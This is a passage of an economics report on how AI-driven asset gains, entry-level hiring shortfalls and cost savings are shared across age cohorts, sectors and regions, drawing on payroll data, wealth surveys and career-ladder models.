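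Norway is an imperfect guide to an AI boom. Listed shares make up about 3% of household wealth there and roughly 20% in the United States, so Americans are far more exposed to share prices. Norway's valuations also rose as interest rates fell, whereas faster growth from AI could push rates up. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) notes that on 1 October 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds had just passed 5.30%, a level rarely seen since 2002. Higher rates lower the price of a given stream of dividends, which helps people who are still saving, but they hurt people who need a mortgage. If AI raises dividends and interest rates together, share prices could climb while young savers buy at better yields than before.

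*Financial and Total Wealth Inequality*, by Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues, finds that in the United States young people with little wealth lose the most and wealthy older people gain. This is close to the result for Norway.

### Who owns shares, pensions and houses

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026) break down American household wealth by year of birth. The table shows figures for 2025, with the stocks column taken from The Deep Dive's *Baby Boomers Control 54% of US Stock Wealth*.

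| Generation | Born | All household wealth | Shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent and earlier | Before 1946 | 12% | 16% |
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 51% | 54% |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 26% | 22% |
| Millennials and Gen Z | 1981 or later | 11% | 8% |

By the second quarter of 2026, boomers headed only 30% of households but held $97.4 trillion, 52% of household wealth, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026). Millennials and Gen Z headed 37% of households and held 11%. The Federal Reserve counts privately held corporations as well as listed ones, so the column for shares covers more than pension savings.

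These figures describe age groups at one date, and people normally build up wealth as they age. Millennials hold 8% of shares, up from 2% in 2020. Economist Writing Every Day's *Average Wealth for Younger Generations Continues To Exceed Past Generations* (2026) compares cohorts and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, though it warns that the youngest group now combines everyone from 18 to 43.

Who gains from rising asset prices depends as much on the mix of assets people own as on the total. In 2025, boomers owned about $24 trillion of shares and funds, $19 trillion of real estate and $10 trillion of claims on traditional pensions, in which an employer promises a set income. Rising share prices don't increase a promised pension, but they make it cheaper for the employer to fund, which benefits shareholders or taxpayers. Younger people's wealth is weighted towards housing. According to Voronoi,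 millennials held 12% of American real estate and 2% of shares and funds at the end of 2022. Norwegian households' wealth is also weighted towards housing at all ages. Young Norwegians are net buyers of both houses and shares, and their mortgage debt peaks at around age 30, while older Norwegians are net sellers.

Ownership is also very unequal within each generation. *The great Boomer hoard* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the richest tenth of boomer households held 71% of their generation's wealth in 2022, while nearly a third of Americans aged 55 and over had no retirement savings. In the second quarter of 2026, the poorer half of all US households held $0.37 trillion in shares and funds, and the top 0.1% held $16.15 trillion. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025, down from the previous survey, but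 that their typical holding had risen 83% to $30,000.

### How much of the AI boom went to each age group

No published estimate appears to split AI's effect on share prices by age, but a rough one is possible. Peck and Phillips report that American households' shareholdings gained $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly rise since at least 2017. Splitting that gain by the ownership shares above gives boomers about $5.8 trillion, Generation X $2.4 trillion, the oldest group $1.7 trillion, and millennials and Gen Z $0.9 trillion. The average boomer household would have gained about eight times as much as the average household headed by someone born after 1980.

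This probably overstates the boomers' part, because the $10.71 trillion includes workplace retirement accounts, which Generation X and millennials are still paying into. Not all of it is due to AI, either. Goldman Sachs strategists, cited by Lichtenberg, attribute 85% of the return on the S&P 500 share index up to mid-May 2026 to technology stocks, but technology firms would have grown somewhat without AI.

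The best survey data are in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Among the 18 million households headed by someone aged 75 or older, median net worth rose 37% after inflation to $504,000 (CBS News, *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*). The youngest families' median fell 23%, and the overall median rose 2% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%*, 2026). The median of the richest tenth of families rose 31% to $3.6 million (Rugaber, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026).

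The picture changes with the starting year. *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* (Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, 2026) finds that since 2019 wealth per household has grown especially fast among people under 40, mostly through financial assets. These figures are averages, which a minority of young people with large portfolios can pull up, while the survey's figures are medians. Both findings can be true, so an analyst could make young people look like winners or losers by choosing which one to report.

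Peck and Phillips describe stock investors as the one group wholly benefiting from AI, but for a 30-year-old who is still buying shares, the benefit depends on whether profits grow to match the prices. Prices may also fall. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A crash would reverse the paper gains of everyone who still held shares. Retirees who sold beforehand would keep their gains, and workers who bought from them would bear the loss.

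### The argument that inheritance cancels everything

If the old pass their gains on to the young, these transfers between cohorts may not matter. Robert Barro's 1974 argument about government debt applies to share prices too. It rests on four premises:

1. Parents care about how well their children live, and expect their children to care in the same way about the grandchildren.
2. Parents already plan to leave something, so they can leave more or less if circumstances change.
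3. They notice the transfer, and can move money between years on the same terms as their children.
4. The people who gain are the parents of the people who lose, dollar for dollar.

Suppose the retiree who gains $500 a year is the mother of the worker who loses $500 a year. She had already chosen how to divide the family's money between herself and her child, and the family as a whole is no richer or poorer than before. She therefore gives the $500 back to her child, and both consume what they would have consumed anyway. The cohort accounts still show a transfer, although the family has undone it.

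The evidence on the first three premises is weak. Sturrock found that extra Social Security has little effect on what relatives give one another, and Americans did not clearly save more after the 1983 reform cut their future pensions. The Norwegian data can't resolve this. Fagereng and colleagues count the sale of an inherited house as the heir's sale, so their results already include some inherited gains. But the youngest group was between about 26 and 46 when the data ended, and most of them had probably not inherited yet.

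In Barro's model all families are alike, which makes the fourth premise true by construction, but real families own very different amounts of assets. For example, two families might each have a child who buys ten shares a year. One pair of parents owns no shares, and the other pair sells all twenty of those shares, gaining $1,000 a year. Even if the second pair gives the whole gain to their own child, that child ends up $500 a year ahead and the other child $500 a year behind. The average for the children's cohort is zero, as the argument predicts, even though one child gains and the other loses.

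Fagereng and colleagues make the same point about houses. When house prices rise, someone who inherits a house and lives in it permanently is no better off, but someone who inherits nothing and wants to buy one is worse off, so the gap between them widens.

Many gains also reach heirs late. Americans over 70 held 19% of household wealth in 1989 and 31% in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and boomers are now between 62 and 80. If a parent invests a $10,000 gain at 3% for thirty years, the heir receives about $24,300. That is worth $10,000 today to an heir who can borrow at 3%, but few lenders accept a hoped-for inheritance as security. To an heir who pays 8% to borrow, it is worth about $2,400 today. The inheritance may also come long after the heir needed a deposit for a house.

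Care in old age can use up the gain before heirs inherit it. Medicaid generally pays for a nursing home only once a patient has few assets left. Suppose a widower has $240,000 of shares, the boom lifts them by 20%, and he then needs $300,000 of care. Ignoring the small amounts the rules let him keep, Medicaid pays $60,000 without the boom and $12,000 with it. His daughter inherits nothing either way, and the $48,000 gain goes to taxpayers. If AI lengthens lives and the price of care keeps pace with wages, care will use up more estates. Some retirees will spend the money themselves. Bank of America's research institute, which Lichtenberg quotes, says older households have "considerable capacity to spend on travel and other leisure categories".

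Barro's argument also assumes that the winners and losers belong to families in the country being measured. Norwegians gained an average of about $10,000 per person from higher valuations, largely at the expense of their own government, whose sovereign wealth fund kept buying assets at higher prices while returns fell. Households will eventually bear that loss through higher taxes or smaller benefits, and Fagereng and colleagues think most of it may fall on the young. Foreign ownership is the larger issue in the United States. If past trends continued, foreigners would own more than half of the capital used there by 2050, and their children would inherit the gains.

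### Recording an uneven inheritance

A cohort can gain on average even when most of its members lose. For the 25-year-olds in the first table, suppose that dividends justify half of the price rise and that each person has one parent aged 65. Suppose also that these parents own 400 shares on average, that the richest tenth of them own 71% of the parents' shares, and that every parent passes on half of their gain in present value.

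| Present value per 25-year-old | Children of the richest tenth | Everyone else | Cohort average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share purchases and sales | −$3,500 | −$3,500 | −$3,500 |
| Inherited part of the parent's gain | +$59,600 | +$2,700 | +$8,400 |
| Total | +$56,100 | −$800 | +$4,900 |

Members of the cohort gain $4,900 on average, but nine in ten lose. The cohort average breaks even if parents pass on 21% of their gains, while the nine in ten who lose break even only if parents pass on 65%. Publishing only the average would show a gain for this cohort under almost any plausible assumption about bequests.

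An account of AI's effects across generations should therefore list inheritance separately and split each cohort by parents' wealth. It should show the share of the cohort that loses and both break-even values. It should count each inheritance in the year the heir is likely to receive it, after care costs and estate tax, and use a higher discount rate for heirs who can't borrow cheaply. It should also separate higher dividends from higher valuations, because all shareholders benefit from higher dividends but only those who sell benefit from higher valuations.

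An analyst also has to subtract the inheritance from the parents' gain. In the table, the average 65-year-old gains $16,800 and gives away $8,400 of it. Crediting the parent with the full gain and the child with the inheritance overstates the two cohorts' combined gain by $8,400 per family.

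## Entry-level jobs and lifetime earnings

Few 25-year-olds can count on an inheritance soon, so an AI boom affects most of them through pay. In the earlier example of a temporary fall in wages, a 25-year-old lost 2.2% of lifetime pay, assuming every worker took the same cut. Missing out on a first job can reduce lifetime pay by more. A would-be accountant whom no firm hires loses this year's salary and the experience that would have led to a senior job ten years later. A cohort that starts work during the AI transition could therefore still be earning less long after hiring recovers.

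### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divide occupations into fifths by exposure score and count the workers of each age in each fifth.

Their headline number has gone from 13% to 16% to 19%, but they changed the method along the way.

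| Version | Data up to | Method | Shortfall at ages 22–25 in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within firms | 16% |
| August 2026, recalculating the earlier date | July 2025 | Simple comparison | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple comparison | 19% |

The 2025 versions compared young workers inside the same firm. This method counts only the difference between a firm's exposed and less exposed jobs, so it would show no gap if the firm stopped hiring for every kind of job. The latest version compares all young workers in exposed occupations with all those in less exposed ones. This involves fewer modelling choices but doesn't exclude the effects of problems at particular firms that have other causes. On this simpler measure alone, the gap widened by four points in eleven months. *No Widespread Displacement,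 but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' short summary of the new version, reports that the within-firm estimates became more sensitive to specification choices after improvements in data processing.

Young people who already had exposed jobs have mostly kept them, so the gap comes from weaker hiring. Separation rates, which measure how often people quit or lose their jobs, have fallen since 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations where AI can do the most.

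### Other explanations for the gap

Jobs exposed to AI also differ from unexposed ones in other ways, most of all in education. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 points less than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls to 9 points. In their sample of firms followed only from 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the graduate share mainly measures how much textbook knowledge a job needs, this comparison removes part of AI's effect, since language models are good at textbook knowledge. If instead the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth.

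The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations did unusually well for young workers in 2020, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. They have since lost about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the 2020 gain and about 17 were a decline from their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

Interest rates are another possible explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, but the sensitivity scores predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they could miss a hiring freeze in offices. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, which is stronger evidence against this explanation.

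Remote work might also matter, since beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance. An analysis of online professional profiles and job postings found that controlling for remote work considerably weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires.

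The size of the gap also depends on whom the data cover. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP records but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in the most exposed jobs gaining ground. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which may explain part of the difference.

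### Studies that find little effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations to official records of their hours and earnings. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, people who used chatbots at work had done no better or worse on either measure than similar people who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. These findings need not contradict the American results, since they describe people who already had jobs.

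The disagreement is about whether AI has reduced early-career hiring. In Denmark, too, early-career employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut young staff no more than workplaces that didn't, which weakens the case that AI caused the fall.

The Danish comparison could still miss an effect. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job, so the comparison workplaces were also exposed to AI. A firm may also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects software to do their work soon or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers. The records end in December 2024, when most firms had chatbots that answered questions but few had agents that could complete a task.

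Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen reached a similar conclusion in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, which *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) cites.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines US unemployment from June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking adds nearly two percentage points to the rate in every year but does not change the comparison.

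Their data are recent, so timing cannot explain why their results differ from the payroll study's. The difference can come from the outcome they measure, because unemployment figures show no loss when a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead. The choice of comparison group also matters. In the payroll records, young workers in exposed jobs that need no degree, such as clerical jobs, have also lost ground. If AI hurts both groups, comparing graduates with non-graduates hides some of the damage.

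Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the pattern is new. They used government records to measure how far 22–24-year-olds fell behind in exposed industries, beyond any change among 35–44-year-olds. By the end of 2025 the young had fallen about 16% behind. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for 2008–09, when generative AI played no part.

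The recent episode does differ from the earlier two, in which employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups. This time the estimate for older workers is slightly positive. A gap this large is also unusual outside downturns. But in household survey data, Meng and Chen found a gap of about 12% using national totals and 2% when they weighted each occupation in each state equally.

| Study | Who might be affected | Compared with | Data end | Result |
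|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 in exposed occupations | Same ages in less exposed ones | June 2026 | Employment 19% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots | Workplaces that do not | December 2024 | No difference |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates | Older graduates, young non-graduates | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
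| Meng and Chen | Ages 22–24 in exposed industries | Ages 35–44, and other industries | End of 2025 | 16% lower, much as after past recessions |

On this evidence, young Americans probably find it harder to get office jobs exposed to AI than they did in 2022. It is still unclear how much of that is due to AI, and the 19% estimate is nearer the top of the range than the middle.

### From 16% to a cohort's loss

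Even if AI caused the whole gap, a 16% relative fall doesn't mean that a cohort has lost 16% of its jobs. Suppose that 30% of a cohort would have worked in exposed occupations. Then the direct loss of employment is at most

0.30 × 0.16 = 4.8%

The fall in total employment can be much smaller than the relative gap in employment between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Of every 100 people in this cohort, 30 would have had exposed jobs and 70 other jobs. Suppose 3.5 of the 30 take other work instead. Exposed employment falls by 12% and other employment rises by 5%, so the relative gap is 16% even though nobody is out of work. Each person who switches widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other.

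The 4.8% is a ceiling only if AI leaves the less exposed jobs unharmed. The latest payroll figures give a higher ceiling. The two most exposed fifths of jobs held 57% of the 22–25-year-olds in the sample, partly because ADP's clients employ more people in such jobs than the average firm does. Multiplying that share by 19%, as before, gives nearly 11%. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in other jobs offset about 4 of the roughly 6 percentage points lost in exposed ones. Employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40, so the young also missed out on growth.

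### How long a bad start lasts

A job that comes late or pays less matters for lifetime earnings only if the effect persists, and the best evidence on that comes from recessions. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated from college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. Many started at worse-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones, and the less advantaged graduates recovered least.

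Suppose a graduate would have earned $60,000 a year for forty years, the discount rate is 3%, and the 9% loss shrinks in equal steps to zero over ten years. The graduate then loses about $27,000, or 1.9% of lifetime pay. If the loss instead stops shrinking after five years and stays at 4.5%, the graduate loses 5.0% of lifetime pay.

Evidence from recessions may understate the earnings losses from an AI transition, because firms start hiring juniors again when a recession ends. If AI keeps doing the junior work, the better employers that graduates used to move up to will have fewer openings. The loss also falls on fewer people. A recession slightly lowers the pay of most of a graduating class, whereas a hiring freeze in occupations exposed to AI keeps some people out of those jobs and doesn't affect the rest.

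Suppose each person who misses out on a job exposed to AI has no pay for a year and then earns 20% less than they otherwise would have. In one case the pay gap closes over ten years, and in the other it never closes.

| | Gap closes over ten years | Gap never closes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each person affected | $119,000 | $334,000 |
| As a share of lifetime pay | 8.3% | 23.4% |
| Cohort average, if 4.8% miss out | 0.4% | 1.1% |
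| Cohort average, if 2.4% miss out | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Higher productivity could easily cover the cohort's average loss. In the milder case, where 4.8% of the cohort is affected, a rise of about 0.4% in everyone's lifetime pay would offset that loss. The people affected would still have lost the price of a small house.

The payroll data contain an early hint about whether the gap in entry-level employment persists. People aged 26 to 30 in June 2026 were roughly 22 to 27 when ChatGPT appeared. For this group, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations trails growth in the least exposed fifth by 5 to 7 points, compared with 18 or 19 points for those aged 22 to 25. The older group may have been hired before firms cut back and kept their jobs, or some may have been unable to enter these occupations at first and done so later. The published counts can't distinguish between these explanations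 because they don't track individuals over time.

### People already in the job and people still to come

When older workers do lose earnings, they lose more. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after several years at one firm. In present value, these men lost an average of 1.4 years of pre-layoff earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For a 45-year-old with twenty years of work left, 1.4 years is about 9% of remaining pay at a 3% discount rate. AI has not caused layoffs like these on a large scale so far, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

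An older wave of automation did harm workers already in the job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that made the change at different times. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because they found clerical and service work instead. But a decade later, women who had been operators were more likely to have stopped working or to be in lower-paying occupations.

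With AI, experienced workers have so far kept their jobs while newcomers have struggled to get hired, the reverse of what happened with telephone operators. One reason is that operators lost their jobs all at once when a city automated its exchange, whereas a firm that uses AI can leave junior posts unfilled as people move on. The other is that younger women who might have become operators could become typists and clerks instead, and clerks are now among the workers most exposed to AI.

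New kinds of work could replace any entry-level jobs that AI eliminates. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026) reports that the economist David Autor and colleagues found that new lines of work in the postwar United States benefited college graduates under 30 the most. In Denmark, 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promote the tools have taken on tasks that did not exist before, such as checking AI output. It is unclear whether these tasks will turn into entry-level jobs, since checking AI output well usually takes experience.

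### Career ladders and the price of waiting

A cohort that finds other work may still lose if it learns less there. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study this in *Immiserizing Automation*, using an overlapping-generations model where people work for two periods. In the modern sector, people must do junior work when young to be able to do senior work when old. In the traditional sector, experience is useless and everyone earns 1 in each period. People differ in their productivity in the modern sector, ψ.

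Machines can do junior work at a cost of χ per unit but cannot do senior work. Let α be the share of the modern sector's output that goes to senior work when nothing is automated. The two wages, for someone with ψ equal to 1, are then

junior wage = χ or 1 − α, whichever is lower

senior wage = α × [(1 − α) / junior wage]^((1−α)/α)

A cheaper machine lowers the junior wage directly. It also raises the senior wage, because each senior person now has more junior work to direct. With R as 1 plus the interest rate between the two halves of a career, someone chooses the modern sector if

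ψ × (junior wage + senior wage / R) > 1 + 1/R

The table uses α = 0.6 and R = 1.5, which is about 2% a year if the two halves are twenty years apart. The interest rate also changes in the full model, but the table holds it fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Saving on junior work | Junior wage | Senior wage | Total pay over life | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
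| 10% | 0.360 | 0.644 | 1.004 | 0.789 |
| 39% | 0.244 | 0.834 | 1.078 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.952 | 1.152 | 0.835 |

A machine that saves 10% leaves total pay in the modern career almost unchanged, but more of it arrives late, so its present value falls by 1.4%. For a person with ψ = 2.1, the modern career was worth 1.68 before the machine and the traditional one 1.67, so they trained for the modern career. With the machine, the modern career is worth only 1.66, so they choose the traditional one, and their lifetime output falls from 2.1 to 2.0.

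A person with ψ = 3 stays in the modern sector and produces 0.011 more than before. Long-run output falls if more than about one person leaves the sector for every nine such people who stay. Asriyan and colleagues prove that output falls when the saving from automation is small enough, because the productivity gain is then close to zero while the shift away from training is not. Automation is immiserizing here because it changes career choices, whereas in Sachs and Kotlikoff's version it works by changing how much people save.

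Whether the modern career becomes more attractive depends on the discount rate and the size of the saving. At an interest rate of zero, the 10% saving would make it slightly more attractive, and nobody would leave. At an R of 1.5, the career is worth less than before unless the saving exceeds about 39%.

People who are already senior when the technology arrives gain immediately. Their pay rises by 7% in the 10% case, and they never worked for the lower junior wage. The model assumes perfect markets, and its outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Any policy that kept young people in entry-level jobs would therefore make someone worse off.

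Asriyan and colleagues studied industrial robots, which replaced junior tasks more than senior ones. US industries where automation concentrated on junior work lost more jobs and ended up with older workers, and their pay rose more steeply with age. The researchers also built a calibrated model that starts from the American economy of 1980 and assumes that the alternative to a career is leaving the labour force. In the model, robots raised total output at realistic cost savings, but so many people left the labour force that almost none of the gain appeared in GDP.

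The savings from AI may be too large to fall in the danger zone. An agent that can finish a junior task on its own costs far less than a junior's time, so the saving exceeds the 39% threshold. Where somebody has to check and correct the result, the saving could well be 10% or 20%. The model also assumes that machines never learn to do senior work. If they do, the later reward that keeps people in the career shrinks too, and more people would be right not to enter it.

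### Who pays for learning

In other models, a similar problem arises through training. A trainee lawyer learns judgement by working beside an experienced one, but no contract can specify how much judgement the trainee will gain, and the firm loses the benefit if the trainee leaves. Firms therefore have too little reason to keep junior tasks for people once software can do them. Asriyan and colleagues contrast their result with models of this kind, where markets fail to reward teaching. In those models, a training subsidy could in principle leave every cohort better off, whereas in their model, where the market is efficient, it only shifts the loss between cohorts.

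Employment counts can miss this damage altogether. A firm might hire as many trainees as before but assign them to weaker teachers because its best people now work alone with AI, and the trainees would then learn less.

*Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* models an economy in which workers learn through the tasks they perform. The amount of learning, how much firms automate, and how quickly workers become managers all depend on one another. The same economy can settle into either of two states, one with a lot of learning and one with little. Cheaper technology raises welfare in the high-learning state, but in the low-learning state it tips the economy into a trap where people have too few skills. The best policy in the model includes a tax on the profits from automation. An economist applying the model to the United States would first have to know which state the country is in.

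*On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur 2026) uses a large set of online résumés to estimate what people learn in each early job that helps them in later ones. In its model, people choose a first occupation with its future in mind, so when automation affects one career path, newcomers take another. This limits how far automation lowers relative wages and spreads the gains more evenly across people with different skills.

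Automating one occupation can also lead firms to automate the jobs above it. If fewer people become financial analysts, for example, experienced candidates for financial manager become scarce and expensive, which gives firms more reason to automate management too. Gaur differs from Asriyan and colleagues largely on what the alternatives offer. In Asriyan and colleagues' two-sector model, people who leave the career ladder enter work where they learn nothing, while Gaur's résumé data show people moving quickly to better-paid and less routine jobs from many starting points.

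### Early losses and slow adjustment

If young people can train for different jobs, data from the first years will make a slow transition look worse than it turns out to be. A 45-year-old bookkeeper can't easily become an electrician, so few people switch at first and the pay gap between the two jobs is wide. Students can train as electricians instead, but they replace older workers one cohort at a time, so the gap may take decades to close.

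Suppose people starting work today in a declining occupation earn 10% less than they would without AI. If that gap lasts for a forty-year career, they lose 10% of lifetime pay. If it closes steadily over thirty years, they lose 5%, and people who enter the occupation fifteen years from now lose only 1.5%. In that case, extrapolating from the early years overstates the loss for today's entrants, and overstates it far more for later cohorts.

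In the ladder model of Asriyan and colleagues, early data could make the transition look better than it is. The gains come first, while firms still have plenty of people who trained before AI, and the shortage of experienced staff appears only when those people retire. Rising pay for senior lawyers and engineers in the 2030s could mean that AI makes experience more valuable, or that too few people are acquiring it. The career choices of students and new workers would help distinguish these explanations. If AI is making experience more valuable, they would move into careers where it raises the value of people's work. If too few people are acquiring experience, they would be avoiding careers whose first years are no longer financially worthwhile.

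## Sectors and regions

Students can avoid a shrinking occupation only if another industry is hiring somewhere they can afford to live. AI lowers costs in some industries sooner than in others, and industries cluster by region, so two people born in the same year can fare very differently. How they fare also depends heavily on who keeps the savings.

### An accountancy firm cuts its costs by a fifth

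Suppose the accountancy firms in a city prepare 1,000 sets of company accounts a year and charge $1,000 for each. Each set costs them $600 in staff pay and $300 in office rent and other bills, which leaves the owners $100. AI then does a third of the staff's work for a fee of $20 per set. Staff pay per set falls to $400, and the total cost falls by 20%, from $900 to $720.

If clients can easily switch firms, rivals undercut one another until the price has dropped by the full $180. The pass-through rate, which is the share of a cost change that reaches the price, is then 100%. If clients can't or don't switch, firms may leave the price at $1,000, and pass-through is zero. The table assumes that clients buy 1% more for every 1% cut in price.

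| Per year | Full pass-through | No pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a set of accounts | $820 | $1,000 |
| Sets sold | 1,180 | 1,000 |
| Clients' gain | +$196,200 | $0 |
| Owners' profit | +$18,000 | +$180,000 |
| AI supplier's revenue | +$23,600 | +$20,000 |
| Total staff pay | −$128,000 | −$200,000 |

Staff lose work in both cases, but they lose more when the price stays up, because clients then have no reason to buy more. For the lower price to restore all the lost pay, firms would have to sell 50% more accounts, so demand would have to rise 2.8% for every 1% cut in price. That is unlikely for accounts that companies must file whatever they cost. Law firms might come closer, since some people currently go without a contract or a will they need.

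The easier it is for staff to change jobs, the less of the lost pay is a personal loss. If everyone who leaves finds work at 10% lower pay, they lose a combined $12,800 a year with full pass-through and $20,000 with none. If nobody finds other work, they lose the whole amount in the last row.

The split between clients and owners also affects age groups differently. Clients can be any age, but partners in professional firms tend to be older than the staff. If partners can sell their stakes for five times yearly profit, those stakes are worth $900,000 more in the case without pass-through. A partner who retires soon collects a share of that increase, and the younger accountants who buy in pay for it.

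Real markets probably lie between the two columns. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulates two firms that set prices with learning algorithms. After an imposed cut in costs, one firm passed on 44% of the saving to customers and the other 56%, close to the 50% that a textbook monopolist with a straight-line demand curve would pass on. The simulation tested only one size of cost cut and involved no real customers.

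Professional services firms may pass on less of their gains to workers, because the law often limits who can provide these services. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) studies employers in tax advice, where firms have to use licensed advisers for many filings. Employers expected financial gains from automation but did not plan to raise pay on a comparable scale. The paper also cites evidence on architects and engineers, whose prices are normally fixed. When those prices unexpectedly rose by 10%, employers' personal net income rose by 8% but their employees' wages did not rise.

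### Firms, workers and AI suppliers so far

Most firms say AI has so far produced few gains to share. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and employment to fall by 0.7%. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. The executives who used AI did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and most of the period the survey covered came before agents could finish a whole task, so it is weak evidence of what firms can save now.

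Small firms can gain a lot from AI tools that someone else builds. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that put AI into the software its sellers already used. Among sellers with annual sales below RMB 5 million, those that adopted it sold 51.6% more per month than similar sellers that did not, mostly through more orders. The smallest firms had the largest percentage gains. Product categories where buyers and sellers had struggled to find each other also grew overall, so adopters were not simply taking customers from other sellers.

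The platform gives each seller a free month and then charges RMB 99 (about $14) a month. A seller with monthly sales of RMB 20,000 would gain about RMB 10,300 in sales. If a tenth of that is profit, the seller keeps roughly RMB 930 after the fee, and the platform gets RMB 99 plus any commission on the extra sales. The split could change if the platform raised the fee once sellers depended on the tool.

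Evidence from larger economies suggests that the gains from AI are concentrated. A PwC survey of more than 1,200 companies found that a fifth of them captured nearly three-quarters of the economic value from AI (Caixin Global, *AI Boom Raises Fears of Uneven Economic Gains*). Suppliers have done well too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI model producers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, and that prices have climbed for memory chips and other data-centre inputs. Effects on jobs and productivity still look small.

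Cheaper computing doesn't always help the firms that buy AI. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that adapt a supplier's AI and sell products based on it. In this model, when computing is expensive to begin with, a fall in its cost can lower the firms' profits, because it also changes what the supplier charges and how hard the firms compete.

RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a model by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle (2026) that accounts for workers moving between jobs. In the model, language models raise total real income by 8.7%, and real wages rise in every occupation. Scientific technicians and administrative workers gain least, while high-school dropouts gain 9.3%, more than most. These even results depend on people changing jobs. The share of workers who are scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, and the share in mechanics and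 transport rises by almost 1.5%. If moving is hard, the gaps widen and some wages can fall even while the economy gains. The estimates also make the strong assumption that results from an experiment on management consultants extend to all occupations, and they don't distinguish a 23-year-old who can train as a mechanic from a 58-year-old technician who probably won't.

A large transfer of income can have a small effect on total demand. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates what happens to spending when AI creates a dollar of rents, meaning profit above the normal return. Exposed workers' losses subtract 2.5 cents of demand, and the gains of shareholders and other workers add back 2.1 cents. If AI rents were 10% of GDP, demand would fall by less than 0.04% of GDP, but exposed workers would still have lost their part of the income.

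### What an exposure map leaves out

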